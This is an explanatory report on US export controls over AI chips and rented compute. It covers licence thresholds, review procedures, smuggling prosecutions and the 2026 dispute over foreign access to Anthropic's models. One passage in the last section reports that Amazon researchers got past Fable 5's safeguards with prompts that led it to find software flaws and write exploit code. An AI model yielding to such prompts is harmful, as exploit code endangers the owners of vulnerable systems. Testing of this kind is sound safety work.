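BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. Customers may use the computing only to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. According to WilmerHale, the definition excludes any system designed or used to generate new content.

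A Chinese retailer could therefore rent 2,000 chips in Norway to sort its product listings without the operator needing a licence. The exception would no longer apply if the retailer also used those chips to run a shopping assistant that generates its own answers. So the operator has to know what the customer runs on the chips, which is harder to verify than the customer's identity.

Data centres that already supplied a significant volume of computing to covered companies before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The legal position is unclear. WilmerHale observe that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition these licences would lift or define "significant", although the 12,000,000 TPP threshold is the obvious candidate. An operator that carries on as before hasn't exported a chip or changed how it uses one. Operators may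 comply anyway, because they can't stay in business without access to American chips.

### Five countries with their own requirement

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of quantity or use, and it also covers transfers within those countries. According to National Law Review, BIS reviews applications by considering US national security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of the country's own export controls, and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement. Weak export enforcement in Indonesia could therefore hurt a Jakarta hospital's application.

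The change is especially awkward for the São Paulo drug company. If it wanted 64 H100s, or eight servers, its order would work out to about 1 million TPP. That would have fit easily within the Diffusion Rule's annual allowance for small buyers, but under the narrower rule that replaced it, the seller needs a licence for even one server. A company in Chile could order thousands of the same chips without a licence, as long as nobody from a D:5 country would use them and no other restriction applied.

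The carve-out for recipients with an American headquarters or parent depends on monthly reports from the supplier, which list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The carve-out doesn't affect § 744.24, so an American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence but still needs one to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese developer.

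Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates among the new destinations, with an exception for preapproved entities, although BIS's summary names only the five. The most likely explanation is an arrangement that BIS had already made in July. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that BIS let the UAE government and approved companies, including the Emirati firm G42 and the local operations of Amazon and xAI, obtain AI chips without licences. Other buyers in the country presumably still need licences.

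The Secretary of Commerce can add a country to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export-control system. Foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion could be added to the Entity List or face temporary export bans. Import restrictions would be a drastic step, since they would hurt Malaysian or Thai exporters that have nothing to do with chips. They would also give a government a reason to police its data centres even if it doesn't share US worries about China.

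The same rule closes another route, in which a company designs its own AI chip and orders it from a foreign factory. The factory must presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and BIS has reduced the ways to rebut that presumption. BIS also requires a licence for any destination if the designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized". Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorized, so those without approved status face immediate disruption.

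### How much computing 12,000,000 TPP is

An operator crosses the threshold with 758 H100s, or with far fewer newer chips. By the National Law Review's figures, three racks of Nvidia's GB300 system come to about 11.7 million TPP, so a fourth rack puts an operator over the threshold. BIS's May 2025 guidance had directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts, roughly ten times the power that 758 H100s draw.

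AI developers commonly train in 16-bit arithmetic, so dividing the threshold by 16 gives the speed of the cluster:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17.

Real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of peak speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so one run of that length performs

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

The Diffusion Rule used 10^26 training operations as its mark for a frontier model in setting which closed models' weights to control. A cluster at the new threshold would need more than ten years to perform that many operations, since it can do only about 1/43 of them in 90 days. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could at best halve the time, because a chip that does twice as many operations at half the bit length has the same TPP.

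BIS could have set the threshold dozens of times higher and still stopped frontier training, but 758 chips are enough to fine-tune a large existing model or run it for many users. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Fine-tuning every weight of a 1-trillion-parameter model on a billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^21 operations, which the cluster could finish in under six hours (arithmetic). The cluster could instead run 47 copies of a model that needs sixteen chips, enough for a sizeable commercial service. BIS evidently intended to cover these uses, since it describes the threshold as a level of computing power that can be used for "training or running" advanced models.

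Customers can still do a lot below the threshold. With 300 H100s, the same fine-tuning job takes about 14 hours and needs no § 744.24 licence. The threshold also limits only computing speed, not how long a customer may keep the chips. A Chinese developer that rented 750 H100s for three years could perform about 2.8 × 10^25 operations, more than a quarter of 10^26 (our calculation). DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, which calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. That would take about five months on 750 chips. V3 was one of the best open models of its day, though it is now well behind. The rule therefore gives Chinese developers a reason to use small, slow training runs but doesn't prevent them from training capable models.

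The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP limits what a data centre can supply to companies that BIS already barred from buying the chips freely. WilmerHale call it notably low because the Diffusion Rule's small-order exception was more than twice as large, but that exception limited what almost any buyer, including those of no concern to BIS, could purchase in a year without a licence. It's harder to explain why BIS allows the barred companies 12,000,000 TPP at all than why it doesn't allow them more. Perhaps it wanted to spare operators from asking about every small account.

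### Whether BIS may license a service

BIS first advised that rented computing fell outside the EAR in a January 2009 opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The firm thinks the new rule materially narrows that position but does not overturn it entirely.

BIS's legal authority is clearest for new shipments. Export law clearly lets it attach conditions to hardware that leaves the country, and a condition on who may have remote access to a chip is similar to the end-use controls that BIS has applied for decades. Its authority is less clear when the use of an exported chip changes. The EAR define an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item, which seems to cover an operator that switches from serving a bank to serving a Chinese AI developer. The objection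 is that the chip stays in the same place with the same operator, and only the customer for a service has changed. BIS's case is weakest for services that began before the rule and haven't changed since.

BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to technology that people use remotely through the cloud. WilmerHale infer from this that BIS thought it needed a new statute. BIS's support is suggestive at most, because an agency can reasonably ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has, but a company that challenges the rule in court will still cite that support against BIS. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reported in mid-November that the bill had passed the House in January but not the Senate. If the Senate doesn't act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors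 will have to reintroduce the bill.

A more bitter dispute concerns the past. The 2023 control covers chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS now says that this phrase always included a data centre where such a company was the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50% of the total computing. It advises companies that broke the requirement to submit a voluntary self-disclosure. Some arrangements fall under only one of the two controls, as these examples show (arithmetic, at 15,832 TPP per H100):

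| H100s at a foreign data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | 2023 control as BIS now reads it (over 50%) | New control (over 12,000,000 TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | Licence | No licence |
| 1,000 | 800 | Licence | Licence |
| 10,000 | 700 | No licence | No licence |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | No licence | Licence |

Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable, and the National Law Review mocks them as retroactive. Their complaint has force, because an operator that read the 2009 and 2014 opinions had good reason to think that renting out chips was lawful. Members of Congress seem to have thought so too. In June 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, co-sponsored a separate bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. According to IANS's *US Lawmakers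 Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), its sponsors argued that existing controls restricted chip sales but did not adequately cover rented computing. Sponsors have an incentive to exaggerate the gap their bill would fill, but they probably would not have described the law this way if BIS's present reading had been widely known.

BIS's best argument is the wording of the 2023 control. "For an entity" is broader than "to an entity", and a data centre that exists mainly to serve one Chinese company is plausibly there for that company. Nvidia seems to take the 50% line seriously. ABP Live, relaying a CNBC report of 17 November, says Nvidia has indicated that it won't sell to customers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. That policy would not affect the deals in the last row of the table, which now need a licence.

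BIS put the rule into force before taking comments, as an interim final rule allows. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's description of the rule on 3 December matched the terms BIS had issued. Comments close on 19 January 2027, four weeks before the deadline for existing services. Operators will therefore probably have to apply for licences or drop their Chinese customers before they know whether BIS will change the threshold.

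## Checking the applicant and deciding a compute request

When the São Paulo drug company orders its 64 H100s, the seller applies for the licence through SNAP-R, BIS's online system. The seller names the buyer, any intermediaries, the company that will receive the chips and whoever will use them. It also gives the chips' classification, quantity and value, and describes the planned use. Officials therefore get much of their information about the foreign company from a business that wants to sell to it.

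### From filing to decision

BIS has nine calendar days for a first review, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of exporters by the Washington think tank CSIS. BIS can then refer the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. A department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair comes from the Commerce Department and decides after hearing the others. A department that still objects can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant secretaries vote, then to a board of cabinet secretaries and finally to the president. BIS must decide the application or refer it to the president within 90 days, though a few kinds of delay don't count, such as the time an applicant takes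 to answer a question.

The departments haven't always had the same information. GAO, the audit office of Congress, recommended that Commerce give the reviewing agencies access to all relevant information and consult them before changing licence conditions, and Commerce agreed to both. Consultation matters because a condition may be the only reason a department dropped its objection.

BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, in 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The average was 60 days in 2024, according to the same report, and 38 days in 2023, according to a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The letter also cites reports that BIS has held routine applications well past the 90-day limit. The approval figures are from fiscal 2023, when BIS approved 85% of nearly 38,000 applications, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip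 Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). The other 15% includes denials and applications "returned without action", often because they were incomplete or needed no licence, so the refusal rate was lower than 15%.

These averages cover every kind of dual-use good, and chip exporters seem to wait much longer. Of the 31 exporters who answered CSIS's survey in early 2026, most of them in the semiconductor industry, 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days. The median was 210 days for firms that sell mainly to China and 135 for the rest, a group of only seven firms. Trade associations distributed the survey, and unhappy firms had more reason to reply. Still, several respondents independently described applications for China that were held at the final stage while BIS's leadership decided on its policy. If that is right, officials learned nothing new about the applicant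 during the extra months. Several firms also said they hired lawyers with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out where their applications stood.

### Who the applicant is

The simplest check is to search for the applicant's name in the government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines its registers of restricted parties. A company on one of these registers, the Entity List, now has very little chance of getting a licence. BIS says it granted 16 new licences for listed companies in the last three quarters of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under President Biden. That works out to a fall from about 44 a month to fewer than two.

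A name search doesn't show who owns a company. At present, a legally separate subsidiary that isn't on a list doesn't inherit its parent's restrictions. BIS's Affiliates Rule would extend them to any foreign company in which listed parties hold 50% or more, as The National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) explains. The rule adds listed parties' stakes together, so 30% held by one and 20% by another are enough. Restrictions also pass down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of the applicant, the applicant is covered, even though the listed company's indirect share is only 25%. But a listed company that holds 49% and appoints the whole board doesn't trigger the rule, because the test is ownership, not control.

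BIS has suspended the Affiliates Rule through 10 January 2027 as part of a trade truce in which China suspended restrictions on rare earth exports. Exporters still have a more limited duty in the meantime, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). This duty, under "Red Flag 29", applies only if the exporter knows that a listed party owns part of its customer. If the exporter doesn't know how much the listed party owns, it must find out or apply for a licence, as Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) describes.

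The remote access rule also requires chip sellers to ask about the data centre's own customers. This is difficult because of the number of companies in between. Nvidia sells chips to server makers, which sell servers to cloud companies, which rent them out, sometimes to other cloud companies. When senators asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 3 December 2026 how his chips had ended up in China, he blamed "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Each company knows its own buyer but has to rely on that buyer for information about the next one.

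Reviewers should also check that the data centre has the power, cooling and space for the chips ordered. In its May 2025 guidance on diversion, BIS treats failure to show this as a red flag. An order for 2,000 H100s needs about 2.6 megawatts. With eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, it fills 63 racks, which take up perhaps 200 square metres including aisles (arithmetic). Many warehouses have that much floor space, so power is the better test. A company with a 500-kilowatt connection could run only about 385 of the chips.

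A good match shows that the chips could run at the site, but not that they will stay there. A buyer can also show the same lease to five sellers. Each seller would see a reasonable order, and only an agency that received all five applications could notice that the building had room for only one order. This is a good reason for a government to review orders that sellers have already checked.

Other red flags need no calculation. In a case described by Maruccia (2025) in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, prosecutors say a front company called Janford Realtor bought hundreds of restricted Nvidia chips with money wired from China. A business with an estate agent's name has no obvious use for AI servers. But some odd patterns have innocent explanations. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but only 1% of the chips in use, according to Head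 Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country because sellers ship them straight to their final destinations. The gap is a reason to ask where the chips went, but it isn't evidence of smuggling.

### What a good check still gets wrong

Suppose 1,000 companies apply for chips and 20 intend to divert them. A check catches 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 10% of the honest applicants. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

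| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intends diversion | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Honest | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 flags (14%) are right. An official who refused everyone with a flag would turn away about six honest companies for each diverter. It makes more sense to treat a flag as a reason to investigate. If a second check with the same error rates looked only at the 114, it would flag about 13 of the diverters and 10 of the honest companies, so more than half its flags would be right. But it would also clear three diverters the first check had caught, raising the number missed from four to seven. In practice the second check would probably do worse, because a well-forged lease can fool both.

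The same check produces a higher share of correct flags where diversion is more common. If 100 of the 1,000 applicants intended diversion, it would flag 170 applicants, and 80 of those flags (47%) would be correct. That supports BIS's decision to require licences for five countries where it thinks the risk is high, provided it has chosen the right countries.

Officials can settle many doubts with company records and intelligence reports, but BIS has little capacity to investigate flags abroad. In fiscal 2025 it completed 54 pre-licence checks, in which it examines a foreign party before the goods leave. That is about one for every 565 of the 30,500 applications, and the invented check would flag nearly 3,500 of them (arithmetic).

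### H200-class chips for China

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the most detailed public conditions for a compute licence. The rule, issued in January, moved some chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies for that review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Bandwidth matters because a chip running a language model spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900, and Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits.

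The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for a Chinese company's offices and data centres elsewhere, so under the January terms the company had a better chance of getting H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur. Nvidia's chips are made in Asia, so chips for China have to pass through the United States first, where a laboratory can test them.

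Several conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any US order or take up factory capacity needed for chips of the same generation or better. It must also show that the total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau is no more than 50% of the total shipped to US customers since the product went on sale. For example, if American customers have received 600,000 H200s, China and Macau together can receive up to 300,000.

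The remaining conditions concern the Chinese customer. The chips must not be for military, military-intelligence or weapons use, and listed parties may not use them remotely. The exporter must describe the customer's physical security and how it screens its own users. The exporter must also list any intended cloud users that are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or have a parent company there. For a Chinese cloud company, this could include nearly all its customers, and the list would change every day. Cloud companies must also promise not to pass on trained weights without permission.

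An independent laboratory, headquartered in the United States and with no financial stake in the deal, must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves. It confirms that the chips are no faster than the application says, which would expose a seller that had relabelled a better chip as an H200. However, speed is the easiest thing in the application to measure, and information about who will use the chips still comes from the customer through the exporter. BIS promises to check the certifications routinely but does not say how.

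The US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee data reported in Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. The committee counted approvals, not deliveries, which may have been far lower. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that Nvidia was still leaving China out of its revenue forecast in late February.

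If every approved chip were as fast as an H200, the total would be about 14 billion TPP, or nearly 1,200 times the remote access rule's threshold (arithmetic). Critics of the policy told reporters that H200s would speed up China's military modernisation. The certifications can keep an honest Chinese cloud company from serving the army, but they don't stop Chinese developers from using the chips to build better models of their own, which is an ordinary commercial use that the rule allows.

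### Approving a data centre in advance

A government can also investigate a data centre once and then let it buy chips repeatedly. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) set up such a scheme. An approved site became a Data Center Validated End User, and American companies could ship chips to it without a separate licence for each order. Applicants had to disclose their current and potential customers, business activities, access restrictions and cybersecurity, according to Silicon UK's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*. They also had to accept reporting duties and on-site inspections by US officials. The host government might also have to give assurances, and BIS limited how many chips each site could receive.

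This approach lets officials examine one site thoroughly instead of skimming many separate orders for it, and it gives the operator a lasting reason to comply. But one wrong approval then covers every later shipment. Holland & Knight report that BIS removed the data-centre scheme in November 2026, along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The Trump administration has made separate agreements with Gulf governments instead. The Emirati AI company G42 had already won approval for Nvidia chips in 2024, after cutting its Chinese ties and rebuilding its data centres. Semafor's *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* (2024) cites people familiar with the sites, who said G42 had removed even unused Chinese parts from older buildings and kept the computing equipment physically separate from cameras and cooling systems. They said it screened customers, staff and visitors, employed no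 Chinese nationals at the sites, and had hired US defence contractors to try to break in. Its monitoring could reportedly detect changes in computing load that might mean a customer was training a large model. These measures are strong on paper, but the account comes from unnamed people, not a published audit.

Good security wasn't enough to get G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, its next licence. In October 2025, after the UAE agreed to invest in the United States, the US approved chips for American companies' projects in the UAE but not for G42, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). G42 said its security already met or exceeded licence conditions. Six weeks later, Commerce approved chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors for each of G42 and the Saudi company Humain, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips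 To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. Public reporting doesn't show any change in G42's security between the two decisions, so diplomacy and investment probably had a large influence on the timing.

Commerce made the sales conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but didn't publish them. G42 (2025) says its own compliance framework, the Regulated Technology Environment, will govern the chips and has approval under BIS guidelines. Outsiders can read the detailed conditions for selling an H200 to China but have no comparable text for these larger and faster systems in the Gulf.

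In July 2026 BIS put part of the arrangement into regulation, with the list of approved buyers described earlier. G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 have approval for only 270 days, until about April 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). After that they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply again, and BIS will consider their compliance record. An approval that expires has an advantage over one that BIS must revoke, because the company has to show it deserves renewal and BIS doesn't have to prove a violation.

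### How chips get past the checks

Most of the detailed evidence on smuggling comes from criminal cases, and much of it is still allegation. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro. According to AP, prosecutors say the group had a company in South-East Asia order $2.5 billion of servers and sent at least $510 million worth on to China. One defendant, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty. Super Micro itself isn't charged.

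NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that in October 2026 prosecutors accused a California dealer of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. One order of 27 servers cost about $7.6 million. At that price, $300 million works out to more than 1,000 servers, or roughly 8,500 H100s.

In both cases the chips went first to a region where sellers mostly needed no licence, so no official had to review the order. The November 2026 licence requirement for five countries addresses this route. Dishonest employees are a harder problem, because the seller prepares the licence application and vets the buyer. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and Super Micro employees, over 130 of Nvidia's B300 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia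 employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). If the allegations are true, the people responsible for catching a false order may have arranged it.

Prosecution counts don't measure how much smuggling there is. Commerce and the Justice Department counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. More cases might mean more smuggling or just more investigators. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is too wide to be much use for setting policy, but even its lower end is larger than the quantity in the California case.

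The largest open investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company with $13.3 billion in recorded contracts for Nvidia hardware, according to Reuters' *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026). Commerce began investigating it in 2024 over possible diversion to China. In June 2025 BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company's premises, and Nvidia put it on a no-sell list. BIS added it to the US trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, according to Infobae's *El Departamento de Justicia de EEUU citó a Nvidia como testigo* (2026). Megaspeed denies the allegations, and the two departments' joint statement announced no charges against it.

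The case has also raised doubts about how independently a seller can vet a major customer. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after the disclosure of an affair with Megaspeed's former chief executive, and the board reinstated him eleven days later. He told senators that he hadn't reported the relationship to the board or the government. He also testified that Nvidia's general counsel had stopped sales to Megaspeed after Nvidia was obstructed when it tried to inspect some shipments. Huang accepts that smugglers have taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but says that Nvidia never knowingly diverted any and has found no proof that Megaspeed did. Prosecutors are treating Nvidia as a witness and not a target, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*. Nvidia's own controls stopped the sales more than a year before BIS blacklisted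 Megaspeed.

### Checking the chips after delivery

BIS does far more checking after delivery than before. In fiscal 2025 it completed 1,786 post-shipment verifications across 73 countries, covering all kinds of dual-use goods. In these checks, officials confirm that goods are where they should be and that the approved user has them. BIS needs the host government's cooperation. Wong has said that Singapore can facilitate US checks on how companies there use advanced chips, and its officers took part in the visit to Megaspeed.

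How much a site visit reveals depends on what the inspector examines. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the defendants filled boxes with dummy servers and put Super Micro labels on them for inspectors to count, while the real servers were on their way to China. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* reports that an audit took place in August 2025. An inspector who switched on a few randomly chosen machines and read the chips' serial numbers would have been much more likely to notice the dummies.

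A chip could also help to verify its location. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most 100 × t kilometres away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is. To make it seem closer, somebody would have to extract its key.

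A dummy server would fail such a test at once, and an operator could run the test every day at almost no cost. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require chip makers to build in some form of location verification. But a chip that never connects to the internet can't respond, so regulators would have to treat a missing response as suspicious and send someone to check. The test also doesn't identify who is using the chip. A data centre in Malaysia could pass every day while a Chinese military contractor rented all its capacity.

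BIS needs the operator's customer records to detect unauthorised remote use, and it can require reports on them as a condition of the licence. Even a false report can help prosecutors, because lying about a customer in a report to BIS is a separate offence that is usually easier to prove than a conspiracy to smuggle.

When a company fails a check, BIS can suspend or revoke its licence or put it on the Entity List. BIS has also withdrawn standing approvals. At the end of 2025 it removed three facilities in China from an older validated end-user programme for other dual-use goods, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026). BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List seventeen months after the site visit. Nvidia had already stopped selling to the company, but until then the Entity List didn't bar other suppliers from shipping to it.

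## Reviewing foreign access to a hosted model

A company abroad can normally use an American AI model by opening an account and paying, without a licensing officer being notified. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that foreign nationals could not use two of the company's models without a licence, then withdrew the requirement eighteen days later. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, export controls had never before restricted foreign access to frontier models. The episode produced plenty of evidence about what a review of hosted access needs, but almost no rules for conducting one.

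### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, through a cyber-defence programme called Project Glasswing. When Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access that month, the White House objected. No licence requirement applied to the model, so the objection was pressure rather than a legal refusal.

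According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released a later model, Mythos 5, on 9 June together with Fable 5, and both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

A week before that release, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order lets developers choose whether to give the government a powerful new model for up to 30 days before any "trusted partners" get it, and whether to select those partners together with officials.

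Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an is-informed letter to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The letter covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

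The dispute began when Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised this. Anthropic says there was little to respond to, because less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests while trying to get its product back on sale, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could check the results.

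In a second letter, sent on 26 June, Lutnick exempted the organisations listed in an annex, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The annex covered more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted, so Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. This order is understandable because officials could go through a list of known institutions, whereas Fable's customers were the general public.

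Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the June controls entirely on 30 June, citing a BIS evaluation of the diversion risks. Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved American organisations, and Anthropic said it was still working with the government to bring in the rest of its domestic and international Glasswing partners. Those foreign partners no longer needed a licence, but they still couldn't use Mythos 5 because an informal control remained in place.

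### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in an analysis on Mondaq. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind the EAR, lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick told Anthropic that officials feared such diversion, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

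Mayer Brown first questions what item was being controlled. Export law covers "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick didn't name that other item. The AI Diffusion Rule had controlled a definite item, the model weights, but Fable customers never receive them.

It is also hard to identify an export. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The three opinions were still on its website when the letter went out, and a bill to give BIS power over remote access was still pending. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls applying export law to mere usage unprecedented.

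The letter's breadth is the third problem. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries, yet a dentist in Ottawa lost access too.

The government can reasonably point out that ECRA expressly mentions telling a particular exporter that it needs a licence as a form of interim control. It can also argue that if a host can't tell its users apart, a requirement limited to Chinese and Russian officers would stop none of them, since they wouldn't sign up under their own names. The second argument is a good one for an emergency order lasting a few weeks but a poor one for a standing policy, because a host with months to prepare can learn who its customers are. Section 4817 also applies to technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process with public comment, and a challenger could fairly question whether that happened for Fable 5.

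Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government in June over the loss of Fable 5. It argued, among other things, that the directive exceeded the Commerce Department's authority, and asked the court to strike it down and block its enforcement. Lutnick withdrew the directive on 30 June, which gave Legion most of what it wanted but lets the government argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion's best answer is that the government stopped voluntarily and could issue the same directive again, which American courts sometimes accept as a reason to let a case continue. Without a ruling on the merits, the Commerce Department can use the same legal theory to restrict another model.

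### How an organisation becomes a trusted partner

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in much the same way without a letter. It had shown the models to the government and, "at their request", started with a small group of trusted partners whose names it shared with officials. Combs (2026), in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, quotes the company calling this a short-term step towards wider availability within weeks. In September, OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in stages, beginning with a limited set of organisations.

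| | Mythos 5 after 26 June | GPT-5.6 preview | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Exemption from a licence requirement | OpenAI's consent to a request | Voluntary agreement |
| Who chooses partners | Commerce Secretary approves a list | Disputed | Developer and government together |
| Foreign organisations | Outside the approved group | Not public | Unclear |
| What comes next | Secretary can change the list at any time | Wider release within weeks | Release on the developer's schedule |

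Accounts differ on who chose OpenAI's partners. OpenAI says it "shared" their participation with the government, while Semafor calls them government-approved. In July a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two people who said the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. The official added that companies still decide the timing and extent of their releases, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of the CNBC report. Both accounts could be true, because a developer that has watched a rival lose two products in an evening would take a government suggestion seriously even without an order.

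The administration finished its framework for these reviews in August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that outsiders were unclear about what "trusted partner" meant and whether a foreign government could be one. At one meeting, attendees could read the document but not photograph it. An organisation that wants to apply therefore has no published criteria to meet and no refusal to appeal. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* says membership may be among the most sought-after in corporate America.

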